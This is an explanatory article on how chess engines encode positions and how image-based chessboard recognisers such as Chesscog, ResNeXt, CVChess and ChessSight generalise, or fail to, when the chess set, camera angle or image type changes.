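# Generalisation failures in game-playing AI when the look of the game changes

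## What a chess engine takes as input

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves from a symbolic description of the position, meaning text or numbers that state which piece stands on which square. The best engines have been stronger than any human player for many years, but an engine cannot pick out a knight in a photograph, however well it plays, because it has no visual input. It can use neither a picture of a plain wooden chess set nor a picture of a set carved in the shape of cartoon characters.

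Many other game-playing systems work from images, and the look of the game can greatly affect how well they perform. Programs that read chessboards from photographs and networks that play Atari games from the screen have failed after changes such as a different chess set or a recoloured background, which leave the rules untouched and would not trouble a human player. Researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution generalisation, which refers to how well a system does on inputs of a kind that its training data did not contain. The chess engine is a useful starting point because its input contains nothing about appearance, and so shows what a system that starts from a picture has to work out first.

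### How a position reaches Stockfish

Stockfish, a free engine and the strongest that runs on an ordinary processor, takes its orders as typed text. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* documents the protocol, the Universal Chess Interface. A separate program draws the board on the screen and sends the engine commands. The command that sets up a position accepts either the word "startpos" or a line in Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), followed by any moves the players have made since. In FEN, the starting position is:

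`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The slashes separate the rows of the board, from Black's back row down to White's. Lowercase letters stand for black pieces and capitals for white ones, with N for the knight because K already means the king. Digits give the number of empty squares. The string then lists the side to move (w for White), the remaining castling rights, a hyphen because no en passant capture is possible, and two move counters. The whole description takes 56 characters.

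Like most modern engines, Stockfish turns this line into bitboards. A bitboard is a 64-bit number with one bit for each square, set to 1 if a piece of a given kind stands there. If a1 is bit 0, b1 is bit 1 and so on, White's knights on b1 and g1 make the number 2 + 64 = 66. The processor can then work out things like attacked squares with a few integer operations.

Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions it reaches. Chess experts originally designed the scoring formula by hand. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a small neural network replaced this formula as the main evaluator in version 12, in 2020. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Stockfish's announcement of the change, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, describes training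 on the evaluations of millions of positions.

The inputs to this network are yes-or-no facts about pieces and squares. For Stockfish 14, the Chessprogramming wiki lists 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 of them per side. Each input combines one of 64 squares for that side's king, one of 11 kinds of piece, and one of 64 squares for that piece. The 11 kinds are the pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens of each colour, plus a single kind for both kings. In any position, at most 32 of the 45,056 inputs are on, one for each piece on the board. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update part of the network's calculation instead of redoing it all, which makes the network fast enough to use throughout the search.

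The 2026 versions have richer inputs of the same sort. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 introduced "Threat Inputs", which encode which pieces are under threat. The code change, which a forum user quoted in the thread *Stockfish TI is coming*, defines each new input as a pair of pieces, each on a particular square. Version 19 dropped some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns. All of these inputs are derived from the list of pieces and squares, so they don't depend on what the pieces look like.

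Stockfish's notes for version 19 describe stricter checks, under which an invalid position or FEN line makes the engine print a critical error and shut down. Image data in place of the FEN line should therefore end the program rather than produce a bad guess about the pieces.

### AlphaZero, Leela and the word "image"

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, receives a position in a form a little more like a picture, as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Six planes hold the pieces of the player to move, one plane for each type, and six more hold the opponent's. Each knight plane has a 1 on every square with one of that player's knights and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record repetitions. The stack includes these 14 planes for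 each of the last eight positions, plus seven planes for the player's colour, the castling rights and two move counters, for a total of 14 × 8 + 7 = 119. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that largely follows AlphaZero's design, uses 112.

Silver and colleagues call this input an "image stack" and process it with a convolutional network, a kind of neural network also used for photographs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights (3×3 in AlphaZero) across its input, so a pattern it has learned to detect in one corner also registers in another. A colour photograph is also a stack of planes, one each for red, green and blue, but its numbers measure only the light that the camera recorded at each point. A vision system would have to work out from those numbers where the knights are, whereas AlphaZero's knight plane gives their positions directly. The term "image stack" can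 therefore mislead readers into thinking that AlphaZero looks at a picture of the board.

An encoding of the pieces is also much smaller than an image. The pieces of the starting position take up 12 planes of 64 bits, or 768 bits, of which 32 are ones. A 256×256 colour image contains 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, 256 times as many.

When White moves a pawn from e2 to e4, two of the 768 bits flip. In an image that the board fills exactly, the move alters two squares of 32×32 pixels, about 3% of the numbers. Dimming the lamp changes nearly every number in the image but none of the 768 bits. A change that is irrelevant to chess can therefore alter far more of the image than a move that decides the game. A system that starts from pixels has to learn which changes matter, whereas the engine's programmers settled this before the engine received any input.

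### Swapping the codes for knight and bishop

An engine can still go badly wrong about which piece is which, without any picture changing. The planes carry no built-in meaning, only an agreed order. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) specifies a chess network with 52 planes, numbered from zero. The player's own pawns go in plane 0, knights in plane 1 and bishops in plane 2, and the opponent's knights and bishops go in planes 7 and 8. Suppose that a programmer connects a finished network of this kind to a chess program and mixes up the two pieces, so that knights arrive in the bishop planes and bishops in the knight planes. The same slip in FEN means writing B for N and N for B, and the starting position becomes:

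`rbnqknbr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RBNQKNBR w KQkq - 0 1`

This line is well formed and has the right number of every piece. It also describes one of the starting positions of Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the back row, so a check for invalid positions should not reject it.

An engine that receives this line will correctly analyse the swapped position instead of the real one. White has 20 legal first moves in both positions, and 16 of them are the same pawn moves. In the real position, the other four belong to the knights on b1 and g1. In the swapped position, they belong to the knights on c1 and f1, where the real board has bishops blocked by their own pawns. Four of the engine's 20 candidate moves are therefore illegal in the real position, and it never considers moving the knight from g1 to f3, one of the most common opening moves.

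Miscoding a piece causes worse errors once the pieces come into contact. A white knight on c7 attacks both a black king on e8 and a black rook on a8, but a bishop on c7 attacks neither. If the knight is coded as a bishop, an engine playing Black would not detect the check and could well propose a move that leaves its king under attack. Counting material would not expose the mistake either, because a knight and a bishop are worth nearly the same. The training code for one of Stockfish's networks initially values them at 781 and 825 units, against 1,276 for a rook.

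If the mix-up affects only the network and the rest of the program has the pieces right, the program would still play legal moves but choose them poorly. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero's search exact knowledge of the rules, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the others. If a knight were coded as a bishop, the network would tend to favour diagonal moves, the program would delete these, and the knight's real moves would share the remaining probability. Searching further ahead would correct some of the errors, though how many is hard to say without running the test.

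The engine fails because the encoding it receives differs from the one it trained on. If the programmer had swapped the planes before training and kept them swapped, the network would have learned that plane 2 holds the pieces that jump, and nothing would have gone wrong. Silver and colleagues report that their training method "worked robustly for many reasonable choices" of input format. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) note in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that scrambling an image's pixels, or encrypting it reversibly, preserves its information content but makes it much harder for people to understand.

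### Four ways to get from a board to a move

Whether an unfamiliar-looking chess set can make a system fail depends on whether the system processes images and, if so, where. Four designs cover the relevant cases.

| Design | What it receives | What a new chess set can do |
|---|---|---|
| Engine alone | FEN, or planes of piece positions | Nothing, because the input stays the same |
| Recogniser plus engine | A picture, which a separate vision system turns into a symbolic position for the engine | Make the recogniser misread a piece, so that the engine analyses the wrong position |
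| Pixel agent | The screen image, which a single network turns into an action | Disturb the same network that chooses the moves |
| Vision-language model | A picture and a question in text, which a general model answers in text | Cause a misreading, a bad move, or an answer in which the two are hard to separate |

A major practical advantage of the recogniser-plus-engine design is that a person can read what the recogniser passes to the engine. If the suggested move looks absurd, the user can compare the FEN line with the board and find, for example, a knight recorded as a bishop. The engine cannot detect the error because it receives the same kind of line whether the recogniser was right or wrong. A recogniser that confuses the two pieces on an unfamiliar set reproduces the code swap exactly.

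Unlike a chess engine, which receives the position of each piece as input, a pixel agent is not told what the objects on the screen are, and it may not form anything like a list of them. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its weights to make those that lead to more reward more likely. When its score collapses after a change of colour, an observer cannot tell from the score alone whether the network is failing to identify the objects or failing to choose the right actions in response to them.

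It is often unclear whether a given chess set is new to a vision-language model, because developers train these models on enormous collections of images and text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect. The designs can also overlap in practice. For example, a vision-language model that reads a photograph, writes out the FEN and passes it to Stockfish is working as a recogniser.

### Why low training error says little about a new kind of input

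The three designs that handle images all depend on learning from examples, and so do the neural networks inside modern engines. In the simplest case the examples are pairs of an input x (a photograph of a piece, say) and a right answer y ("knight"). A network with weights θ turns the input into an answer f(x; θ), and a loss function L measures how wrong that answer is. Training looks for the weights that make the average loss over the N training examples as small as possible:

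minimise over θ:  (1/N) · Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ),  for i = 1, …, N

AlphaZero's training follows the same pattern, although it too uses reinforcement learning and has no human-labelled examples. Its loss for a single position is (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖². The first term compares the network's predicted result v with the game's actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p agree with the probabilities π found by the search, and the third discourages large weights. The positions came from 44 million games the program played against itself.

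Those games shaped AlphaZero's training distribution, which is the range of inputs a system trained on and how often each kind appeared. For a recogniser, the training distribution might be photographs of two wooden sets under office lighting. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it received in training. In the kind that matters most here, the inputs x change but the right answer y for each input does not, so P(x) and Q(x) differ but P(y | x) = Q(y | x), where P describes training and Q describes use. For example, the right answer for a photograph of a glass knight is "knight" whether or not the photograph was in the training set.

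Swapping the code causes a different sort of failure from changing the chess set. After the swap, the same array of bits stands for a different board, so the right answer for a given input changes. No amount of extra experience under the old code would help, though more varied experience might help with a new chess set.

The change of inputs can do so much harm because the formula contains only one term for each training example and nothing else. Two settings of the weights that give the same answers on all N examples get the same average loss, even if they disagree about every other picture. Developers can estimate the error rate on new pictures from the same distribution by holding back a random part of their data and testing on it after training. Neither the training error nor this test guarantees anything about pictures of another kind. If the system still does well on them, the reason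 must be the design of the network or the variety of its data.

Suppose that in every training photograph the bishops are taller than the knights, as they are in most standard sets. A recogniser could tell the two apart by the horse's head or by height. Neither rule makes mistakes on the training photographs or on held-back photographs of the same sets, and nothing in the training formula favours the horse's head. Height is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. On a set with tall knights and short bishops, the height rule would label every knight a bishop and every bishop a knight.

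An engine's network also has a training distribution, which consists of positions rather than pictures. The design of the chess set therefore cannot take the engine outside that distribution, though a sufficiently unusual arrangement of the pieces might.

Developers whose system fails on new inputs rarely retrain it from scratch. They can use transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task or dataset for another. The common method is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on examples of the new kind, often far fewer than the original training needed. A zero-shot test measures the system in the new setting without any further training. If a recogniser scores badly zero-shot but well after fine-tuning on a few photographs of a new chess set, it had already learned something useful about chess pieces, but not enough to identify the new ones without further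 training.

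## A piece classifier shown a different chess set

In *Determining Chess Game State From an Image*, Wölflein and Arandjelović (2021) come close to directly testing what happens when the chess set changes. They trained Chesscog, a recogniser from the University of St Andrews, on computer-generated pictures of one set, then tested it on photographs of a real one. It read no board entirely correctly. After a little more training on two photographs of the new set, it read 24 of 27 boards without a mistake.

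### From photograph to FEN

Chesscog finds the board, detects which squares are occupied, and then classifies the piece on each occupied square. It finds the board with older geometric methods and uses a separate neural network for each of the other two steps.

The board finder converts the picture to greyscale, marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and looks for straight lines through them. It typically finds about 200 lines, most of them near-duplicates. It sorts the lines into two groups by angle, then merges the near-duplicates. A chessboard has nine lines in each direction, but pieces can hide some of them, and straight edges elsewhere in the picture can add false ones.

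The program then has to undo the perspective that makes distant squares look smaller. It does this with a homography, a 3×3 matrix H that maps points on a flat surface in the picture to points on a regular grid. A point (x, y) in the picture goes to

u = (h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃) / w,  v = (h₂₁x + h₂₂y + h₂₃) / w,  where w = h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃

Only the ratios between the nine entries matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Each matched point supplies two equations, so four points are enough. Chesscog picks four line crossings that form a rectangle on the board, tries every size for that rectangle from 1 to 8 squares each way, and computes H for each. If the size is right, the other crossings should land very close to whole-number coordinates. It keeps the H that fits the most crossings, tries new rectangles until at least half of the crossings fit, and then recalculates H from all the crossings that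 fit. If an outer line of the board is still missing, it compares the two possible sides and adds the line where the picture has stronger edges.

The occupancy network receives a crop of each square, with a margin around it, and classifies the square as empty or occupied. Skipping this step caused many false detections. The piece network needs tall crops because a king's crown can extend well beyond its square in the picture. A tall crop of an empty square can therefore contain almost all of a rook on the square behind.

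The piece network receives only the occupied squares and classifies each as one of six types of piece in one of two colours, which makes 12 classes. Chesscog mirrors the crops from the left side of the board so that the square being classified is always at the bottom left. The results provide the piece positions for a FEN line. The user has to state which player's side the camera was on. *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) points out that a single picture also does not generally reveal whose turn it is or who may still castle, so the rest of the line has to come from elsewhere.

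### One chess set in 4,888 positions

No large collection of labelled chessboard photographs existed in 2021, so Wölflein and Arandjelović made their own pictures. They took 2% of the positions in 2,851 games played by Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time. Removing duplicates left 4,888. A script set up each position with a 3D model of a chess set on a wooden table. It turned the pieces at random and moved them slightly off centre, varied the lighting, and placed the camera at an angle of 45 to 60 degrees to the board. They used about 90% of the pictures to train networks and 3% to choose between them, which left 342 for the final test.

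The pictures vary in position, light and angle, but they all show the same chess set, so their 104,893 occupied squares are examples of only one design. The 342 test pictures also show that set, so a high score on them is almost no evidence of how well the classifier would recognise pieces from a different set.

A developer described the same problem in a fast.ai forum thread, *Train on one dataset, Predict on a different but similar one*. Their classifier scored over 99% on held-out photographs of regulation pieces, but below baseline on their own wooden set. One respondent blamed the random split between training and validation pictures, and recommended splitting by chess set instead, with the regulation pieces for training, a glass set for tuning and the wooden set for testing. With that split, the validation score would have shown the weakness before the developer tried the wooden pieces.

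### Errors per square and errors per board

On the 342 test renders, Chesscog misread 0.23% of the squares (the per-square error) and read 93.86% of the boards with no mistake (the board accuracy). Board accuracy matters more to anyone passing the position to a chess engine, since one wrong square can change the best move.

The two figures don't fit together in the obvious way. If each square had a 0.23% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 64 right would be

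(1 − 0.0023)^64 ≈ 0.863

That is a board accuracy of about 86%, or 47 misread boards out of 342. Chesscog misread 21, so its errors must have clustered on fewer boards.

The clustering comes almost entirely from one picture. Of the 21 misread boards, 20 had a single wrong square. An error rate of 0.23% across the test's 342 × 64 = 21,888 squares is about 50 errors, so roughly 30 must be on the remaining board. Chesscog also failed to locate the corners on one test board, very probably the same one, and a misplaced grid can cause dozens of squares to be misread at once. Without that board, the error rate is 20 in 21,824, or 0.09%. The independence formula then predicts a board accuracy of 94.3%, close to the actual 321 out of 341, or 94.1%. The two networks' mistakes therefore look close to independent, and the mismatch probably comes from the board finder.

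The piece network made only three of these errors, confusing a knight with a bishop twice and a pawn with a rook once. Wölflein and Arandjelović had Chesscog warn the user whenever the position it read broke the rules of chess, but 20 of the 21 misread boards were legal positions, so the warning would have caught only one.

### A real set, before and after two photographs

To test Chesscog on a new set, Wölflein and Arandjelović played a game on a physical board and took 27 photographs, one after each move, from the side of the player whose turn it was. Chesscog's networks had trained only on renders of the original set, and it misread an average of 9.33 squares per board in the photographs, compared with 0.15 in the test renders.

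An error on 9.33 of 64 squares is about 15%, far better than random guessing among 12 pieces and "empty", which would get about 59 squares wrong. But at least half the squares on a chessboard are empty, and these may well have been easier to classify, so the 15% probably understates how badly Chesscog did on the pieces. The errors did not come from the board finder, which located the corners in all 27 photographs without any adjustment, since a chessboard's lines form the same grid whichever pieces stand on it.

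The repair required two photographs of the new set in the starting position, one from each player's side. Because the starting position is always the same, the program can label each crop automatically once the board finder has located the squares. For example, the piece on g1 is always a white knight, whatever it looks like. The two photographs supply 2 × 64 = 128 examples for the occupancy network and 2 × 32 = 64 for the piece network, including 16 of a black pawn but only two of a black king.

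Wölflein and Arandjelović then fine-tuned both networks on these crops, starting with the final layer and continuing with all layers at a tenth of the learning rate. The error fell to 0.11 squares per board, or three squares in total across the 27 photographs. Each error was on a different board, so 89% of the boards had no errors. All three misread positions were illegal, and the warning would have caught them.

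To achieve this, the piece network needed data augmentation as well as fine-tuning. Augmentation randomly alters the training images to add variety. Without it, Chesscog averaged 2.3 wrong squares and read 44% of the boards perfectly. Training made about 250 passes over the 64 piece crops, and a network trained that many times on identical pictures can learn to classify them by accidental details, such as the exact slant of a piece or the light on it. Augmentation turned those passes into about 16,000 different pictures by slanting, scaling and shifting the crops and varying their brightness, contrast and colour.

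Slanting helped most, and Wölflein and Arandjelović attribute this to its similarity to real perspective distortion. The two photographs show each piece only on its home square, so they contain very few of the angles at which it will appear later in the game. A slanted copy of the knight on g1 looks a little like the same knight further up the board.

These alterations also leave a shortcut in the starting position. The white queen stands on a light square in both photographs and the white king on a dark one, so the network could tell them apart by the colour of the square. The earlier training on renders, where kings and queens stand on squares of both colours, probably discouraged this. The test might not have revealed the problem, since kingside castling leaves the king on a square of the same colour, and 27 photographs cover only the first 13 or 14 moves by each player.

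### New pieces and real photographs at once

The 89% board accuracy is a rough estimate. A standard 95% interval, which treats the 27 photographs as independent, would run from about 71% to 98%. The real uncertainty is larger because each position differs from the previous one by a single move.

A more serious limit is that the test covered only one new set, and some sets are much harder than others. The forum developer's wooden king had no cross and the bishop had no notch, and one person who replied was not confident of being able to name the pieces either. A crop of a single piece from a set like this may not be enough to identify it, and a recogniser would then have to compare it with the other pieces on the board. Five years after Chesscog, Govind and Arandjelović similarly write that recognising an unseen set without adaptation "remains the more demanding problem". Photographs of the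 starting position avoid this difficulty because they show which piece is which.

The photographs were also taken from angles close to a player's normal view. In *End-to-End Chess Recognition*, Masouris and van Gemert (2023) applied the two-photograph method to pictures from a much wider range of angles. Chesscog found the board in only 34% of them and read 2.3% of the boards perfectly.

The hardest result to interpret is the 9.33 wrong squares before fine-tuning, because the chess set and the type of image changed together. The training pictures were renders, while the new ones were photographs, with a real camera's noise, colours and lighting. Either change could have caused most of the errors. Rendering a second 3D set in the same way would have separated their effects, but Wölflein and Arandjelović did not run that test.

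Other work suggests that both changes can do serious harm. The forum developer's classifier failed when moved from photographs of one set to photographs of another, with no renders involved. *CVChess* (Abeykoon, Kasundra and colleagues, 2025) also trained on photographs of one physical set, and its per-square accuracy fell from 98.93% to 65.17% on photographs of a different one, although the phone, angles and lighting changed too.

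### Adapting to photographs without labels

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Approaches for Chessboard Recognition* (2024) examines the step from render to photograph. Jabbour, Benoit-Jeannin and colleagues started with 500 photographs of a real board from above and built a 3D set to imitate it, reshaping the knights, bishops and rooks and copying the colours and lighting. They then rendered 4,500 boards and cut them into 288,000 labelled squares. Because the renders imitate the set in the photographs, the design of the pieces changes much less than it did for Chesscog.

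In a test with equal numbers of each piece and of empty squares, a network trained only on these renders scored 99.17% on new renders but 57.59% on the photographs, which the renders closely imitated. A network trained on labelled photographs scored only 36.56% on the renders.

Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to close this kind of gap with unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Jabbour and colleagues tried two methods, and both push the network to represent renders and photographs in a similar way internally, so that what it learns from labelled renders carries over. In the adversarial method (DANN), a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the internal representation whether a square came from a render or a photograph. The main network's feature extractor, the part that produces this representation, trains to minimise

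L_y − λ·L_d

where L_y is the error in naming the pieces on the renders, L_d is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the extractor for making the discriminator fail. The other method, CORAL, has no discriminator. It measures how the internal features vary together, once for renders and once for photographs, and penalises the difference between the two covariance matrices.

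| Training data | Accuracy on photographs, equal share of each class | Accuracy on photographs, natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled renders only | 57.59% | 87.43% |
| Labelled renders and unlabelled photographs, CORAL | 85.43% | 89.91% |
| Labelled renders and unlabelled photographs, DANN | 83.59% | 92.31% |
| Labelled photographs | 93.00% | 95.18% |

On the equal mix, CORAL closed almost 80% of the gap between renders and labelled photographs. The gains are much smaller on the natural mix, where a program that always answered "empty" would score about 70% because that share of squares is empty. DANN's 92.31% accuracy means about five wrong squares per board. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1% of boards would be perfect. The figure would be higher if errors were concentrated on certain boards, but Jabbour and colleagues do not report board accuracy.

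Adaptation may not explain all of the improvement. The renders-only network kept its image-processing layers fixed, while both adapted networks could retrain the last three, which may have helped by itself. Jabbour and colleagues also used labelled photographs to choose the settings. DANN's accuracy on those photographs ranged from 76.5% to 85.0% depending on the settings, and a user with no labels would not have known which to pick.

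Chesscog did far better after fine-tuning, with 0.11 wrong squares per board, but the comparison is loose because views from above hide much of what distinguishes the pieces, and even the network with labelled photographs got about three squares per board wrong. Still, a player with a new set can photograph the starting position in a minute, and the correct labels are already known. Unsupervised adaptation seems more useful for pictures that already exist, such as an archive of old games where nobody can set up the pieces again.

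Developers can also widen the training data from the start. *ChessQueries model weights* (Seytre, 2026) describes a recogniser trained jointly on Chesscog's renders and two other datasets, including the photographs that Masouris and van Gemert collected.

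## Photographs from any angle: ChessReD and later recognisers

Chesscog's test photographs came from roughly where a player would sit. To test recognisers on pictures a spectator might take, such as from the corner of the table, Masouris and van Gemert collected the Chess Recognition Dataset (ChessReD). It has 10,800 photographs, taken at angles from low over the table to directly overhead.

ChessReD contains photographs of 100 recorded games, chosen to cover a wide range of openings and replayed on a physical board. The board was photographed after each move with one of three phones, and the labels came from the game records. The lighting also varies, but every photograph shows the same chess set, a type common in clubs.

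Consecutive photographs of a game differ by a single move, so a random split would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the test set. Masouris and van Gemert therefore kept each game whole and assigned 6,479 photographs to training, 2,192 to validation and 2,129 to testing. All three splits use the same chess set, board and phones. A recogniser trained on ChessReD is tested on new positions from many angles but, as with Chesscog's renders, not on new pieces.

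### Chesscog on ChessReD

Even after fine-tuning on two pictures of the starting position, Chesscog found the board in only 732 of the 2,129 test photographs and read 2.3% of them perfectly. It misread an average of 42.87 squares per board. The test boards have about 21 pieces each, so a program that labelled every square empty would have made about half as many mistakes.

Many of Chesscog's errors came from its board finder, whose settings suited the narrow range of camera angles in the original renders. When the board finder fails, the networks that follow receive crops of the wrong parts of the picture. Even among the 732 photographs where Chesscog found the board, it read only 6.69% without a mistake. At that rate, a perfect board finder would have raised its overall board accuracy from 2.3% to only about 7%. The two photographs used for fine-tuning were both taken from players' viewpoints,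 and the alterations used in data augmentation cannot turn a side view of a knight into a view from above.

Two published figures conflict, so it is unclear how badly Chesscog misread the boards it did find. An average of 12.96 wrong squares would be 20% of the board, but Masouris and van Gemert put the per-square error at 39.57%, which would be about 25 squares. Chesscog would be better than a program that labelled every square empty if the first figure is right, but worse if the second is.

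Chesscog did no better on tournament video. In their 2023 paper *VICE*, Zhu, Wong and McPhee ran it on frames from broadcasts of four games. In one game, it found the board in 24.7% of the frames and read no position correctly. Another recogniser, LiveChess2FEN, found the board in 97.1% of the frames from that game but also read no position correctly. Zhu and colleagues point out that when the camera is low, the image of a square may contain only the base of the piece, and some sets use the same base for every piece. Players' hands also hid parts of the board.

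### A different winner on each dataset

Masouris and van Gemert instead used a single network to predict the contents of all 64 squares directly from the whole photograph, with no separate board finder. They trained a ResNeXt, a large convolutional network, from scratch on ChessReD. They also trained another copy on Chesscog's renders to compare the two designs on both datasets.

| Test pictures | Boards with no mistake, Chesscog | Boards with no mistake, ResNeXt | Wrong squares per board, Chesscog | Wrong squares per board, ResNeXt |
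|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesscog's renders | 93.86% | 39.76% | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| ChessReD | 2.30% | 15.26% | 42.87 | 3.40 |
| ChessReD, only boards that Chesscog found | 6.69% | 15.30% | 12.96 | 3.35 |

Chesscog won easily on the renders because they suit its assumptions. The camera angle varies little, so its geometric method almost always works, whereas ResNeXt has to learn the same geometry from examples.

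ResNeXt also has more to learn about the pieces. Chesscog uses the same piece network on every square, so a picture of 21 pieces gives it 21 examples for its 12 classes. ResNeXt has separate outputs for each square. Pawns cannot stand on the first or last row, so there are 12 × 64 − 32 = 736 possible combinations of piece and square, and the same picture covers only 21 of them. Masouris and van Gemert acknowledge that ResNeXt could not recognise a piece on a square where that piece had never appeared in training.

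If only one of these datasets had existed, readers would have had a clear but possibly wrong idea of which design is better. A program that assumes a certain camera angle has an advantage on the rendered images, and a score of 93.86% doesn't show how much the result depends on that assumption.

The two systems in the ChessReD comparison had very different training data. ResNeXt trained on 6,479 photographs of the chess set used in the test, while Chesscog trained on renders of another set and on two photographs. ResNeXt's advantage could therefore come from its design, its data or both. Masouris and van Gemert had marked the corners of the board in 1,442 of the training photographs, enough to cut out the squares and train Chesscog's networks on views from every side, but they did not report trying this.

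The table also does not measure how well either ResNeXt would transfer to unfamiliar pictures, since each copy was trained and tested on a single dataset. The copy trained on renders might have failed completely on the photographs.

### Erasing the marks on the board

Chesscog relies on the user to say which way round the board is, so when Masouris and van Gemert tested it on ChessReD, they tried every orientation of each board it found. ResNeXt had to work out the orientation from the photograph. The pattern of light and dark squares is not enough to determine the orientation, because it looks the same after a half turn. A recogniser that gets the board the wrong way round can name every piece correctly and still produce a useless position, for example by recording a pawn on d5 when it is on e4.

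Masouris and van Gemert suspected that ResNeXt was using marks printed on the board, including coordinates and a bishop logo. They took 30 test photographs that the network had read perfectly, edited out the marks, and ran the network again. Ten were from early in a game (fewer than 30 moves), ten from the middle and ten from late on (more than 75 moves). ResNeXt still read all ten early boards perfectly, but only six of the middle ones and four of the late ones. Its overall accuracy fell from 100% to 66.6%.

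This fits their prediction. Early in a game, most pieces are still near their starting squares, so the position shows the orientation. The network depends more on the marks late in a game, when few pieces remain and they may be anywhere.

Using the coordinates to orient the board is reasonable, since they mean the same thing on any board that has them, but the logo is a shortcut because its position indicates the orientation only on this type of board. Masouris and van Gemert erased both together, so the test cannot show how much the network relied on each. Some of the late-game failures may have been unavoidable, since even a person can struggle to orient an endgame without coordinates.

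With ten photographs per group, the difference between six and four could easily be chance, though the difference between ten and four probably isn't. The early boards also suggest that the editing alone did little harm. Knowing whether the misread boards came out rotated by a half turn would give more direct evidence, but Masouris and van Gemert do not report this.

### Later recognisers on familiar pieces

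CVChess, the 2025 recogniser from Abeykoon and colleagues, did much better than ResNeXt after training on the same dataset. It finds the largest four-cornered outline in the photograph, warps it into a 400×400 view from above, and passes the whole board to a convolutional network. It read 1,145 of 1,790 test boards perfectly, or 63.96%. The full test set has 2,129 photographs, though, and Abeykoon and colleagues say they lost about a sixth of their images because the program failed to find the board. If the missing photographs count as failures, the board accuracy is 54%.

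Abeykoon and colleagues credit the flattened view for most of the improvement over ResNeXt. The network's design probably helped too. It reduces the image to an 8×8 grid of features, one cell per square, and applies the same classifier to every cell, so an example of a bishop on c4 also helps it recognise a bishop on f7.

The flattening step is still unreliable. At steep angles, the program tends to place the far corners too close in, which shifts the grid. In one example, a slightly steep angle led to 25 wrong squares.

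Seytre built ChessQueries, released in August 2026, on DINOv2, an image network that Meta had trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. A decoder uses learned "queries" for the squares to extract the contents of the board from DINOv2's features. The training data included ChessReD, Chesscog's renders and a third dataset, SLCC.

ChessQueries therefore differs from ResNeXt in its pretraining, the variety of its data and its architecture, and any of these could affect how well it recognises a board. Seytre's model card has no ablation, a test that removes one factor at a time, to separate their effects. CVChess does show that a recogniser can greatly improve on ResNeXt with ChessReD as its only chess data.

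It is also unclear how well ChessQueries would do on an unfamiliar chess set. It was trained partly on ChessReD, so the pieces in the ChessReD test had already appeared in its training data. The model card shows example predictions on four datasets, one more than it was trained on, but gives no accuracy figures for any of them.

The recogniser that Govind and Arandjelović described in October 2026 has been tested even more narrowly. It uses two networks from the R-CNN family, which find objects in a picture and draw boxes around them. One finds the pieces, and the other finds eight labelled points around the edge of the board, which give its position and orientation. Both networks work on the original picture, so an error in locating the board doesn't affect the search for pieces, whereas it can in Chesscog.

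Govind and Arandjelović trained and tested this system on Chesscog's renders, which show a single chess set from a narrow range of angles. It read 76.61% of the boards perfectly, well below Chesscog's 93.86% on the same dataset. The errors came from locating and identifying the pieces. When Govind and Arandjelović supplied the true bounding boxes and names of the pieces, the predicted board geometry put every piece on the right square in all 342 test pictures.

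A common mistake by the piece finder was to take the head of a bishop, king or queen for an extra pawn. Govind and Arandjelović suggest that, because a tall piece hides most of a pawn in some training pictures, the network may have learned to report a pawn wherever it finds the head of a larger piece. Such a shortcut would cause errors even on familiar pieces.

### Tests with a chess set absent from training

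Two of these recognisers, CVChess and a 2026 system called ChessSight, have been tested on photographs of a set that was not in their chess training data. For CVChess, Abeykoon and colleagues replayed Garry Kasparov's 1999 win against Veselin Topalov on another set and photographed each of the 89 positions from five viewpoints. CVChess's accuracy fell to 65.17% over all squares and was only 54.06% on occupied squares.

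Unfamiliar pieces cannot fully explain this, because CVChess also misread empty squares. At least half the squares on a chessboard are empty, so these two figures are consistent only if CVChess misread at least 24% of the empty ones. Many of these errors probably came from a misplaced grid, glare, the new board's appearance, or tall pieces that leaned across neighbouring squares in the flattened view.

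ChessSight did far better on an unfamiliar chess set. Its developer, tchauffi, reports in *ChessSight detector v0.2.0* that the piece finder was trained on 20,000 renders and no photographs of chessboards. On 306 ChessReD test photographs, ChessSight read 99.32% of the squares correctly and 71.24% of the boards perfectly. CVChess had a lower board accuracy despite training on thousands of photographs of the same chess set, though its test was larger. The 306 photographs appear to be those from the three test games for which Masouris and van Gemert marked the board corners.

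The renders are much more varied than Chesscog's. The camera circles the board at elevation angles of 8 to 75 degrees, the lighting and background change, and chess clocks and other objects appear nearby. The renders use two chess sets, and a script varies the pieces of one, for example by giving its rooks between three and eight battlements.

These renders account for only part of ChessSight's success, because tchauffi started from a detector already trained on large collections of everyday photographs. ChessReD also guided development. The worst confusion in real photographs was queens mistaken for kings, so tchauffi gave the rendered queen a small crown. ChessReD's validation photographs, which show the same chess set as the test photographs, were used to adjust the detector's confidence scores. The networks did not train directly on any ChessReD photographs, but the test was less unfamiliar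 than one using a chess set tchauffi had never examined.

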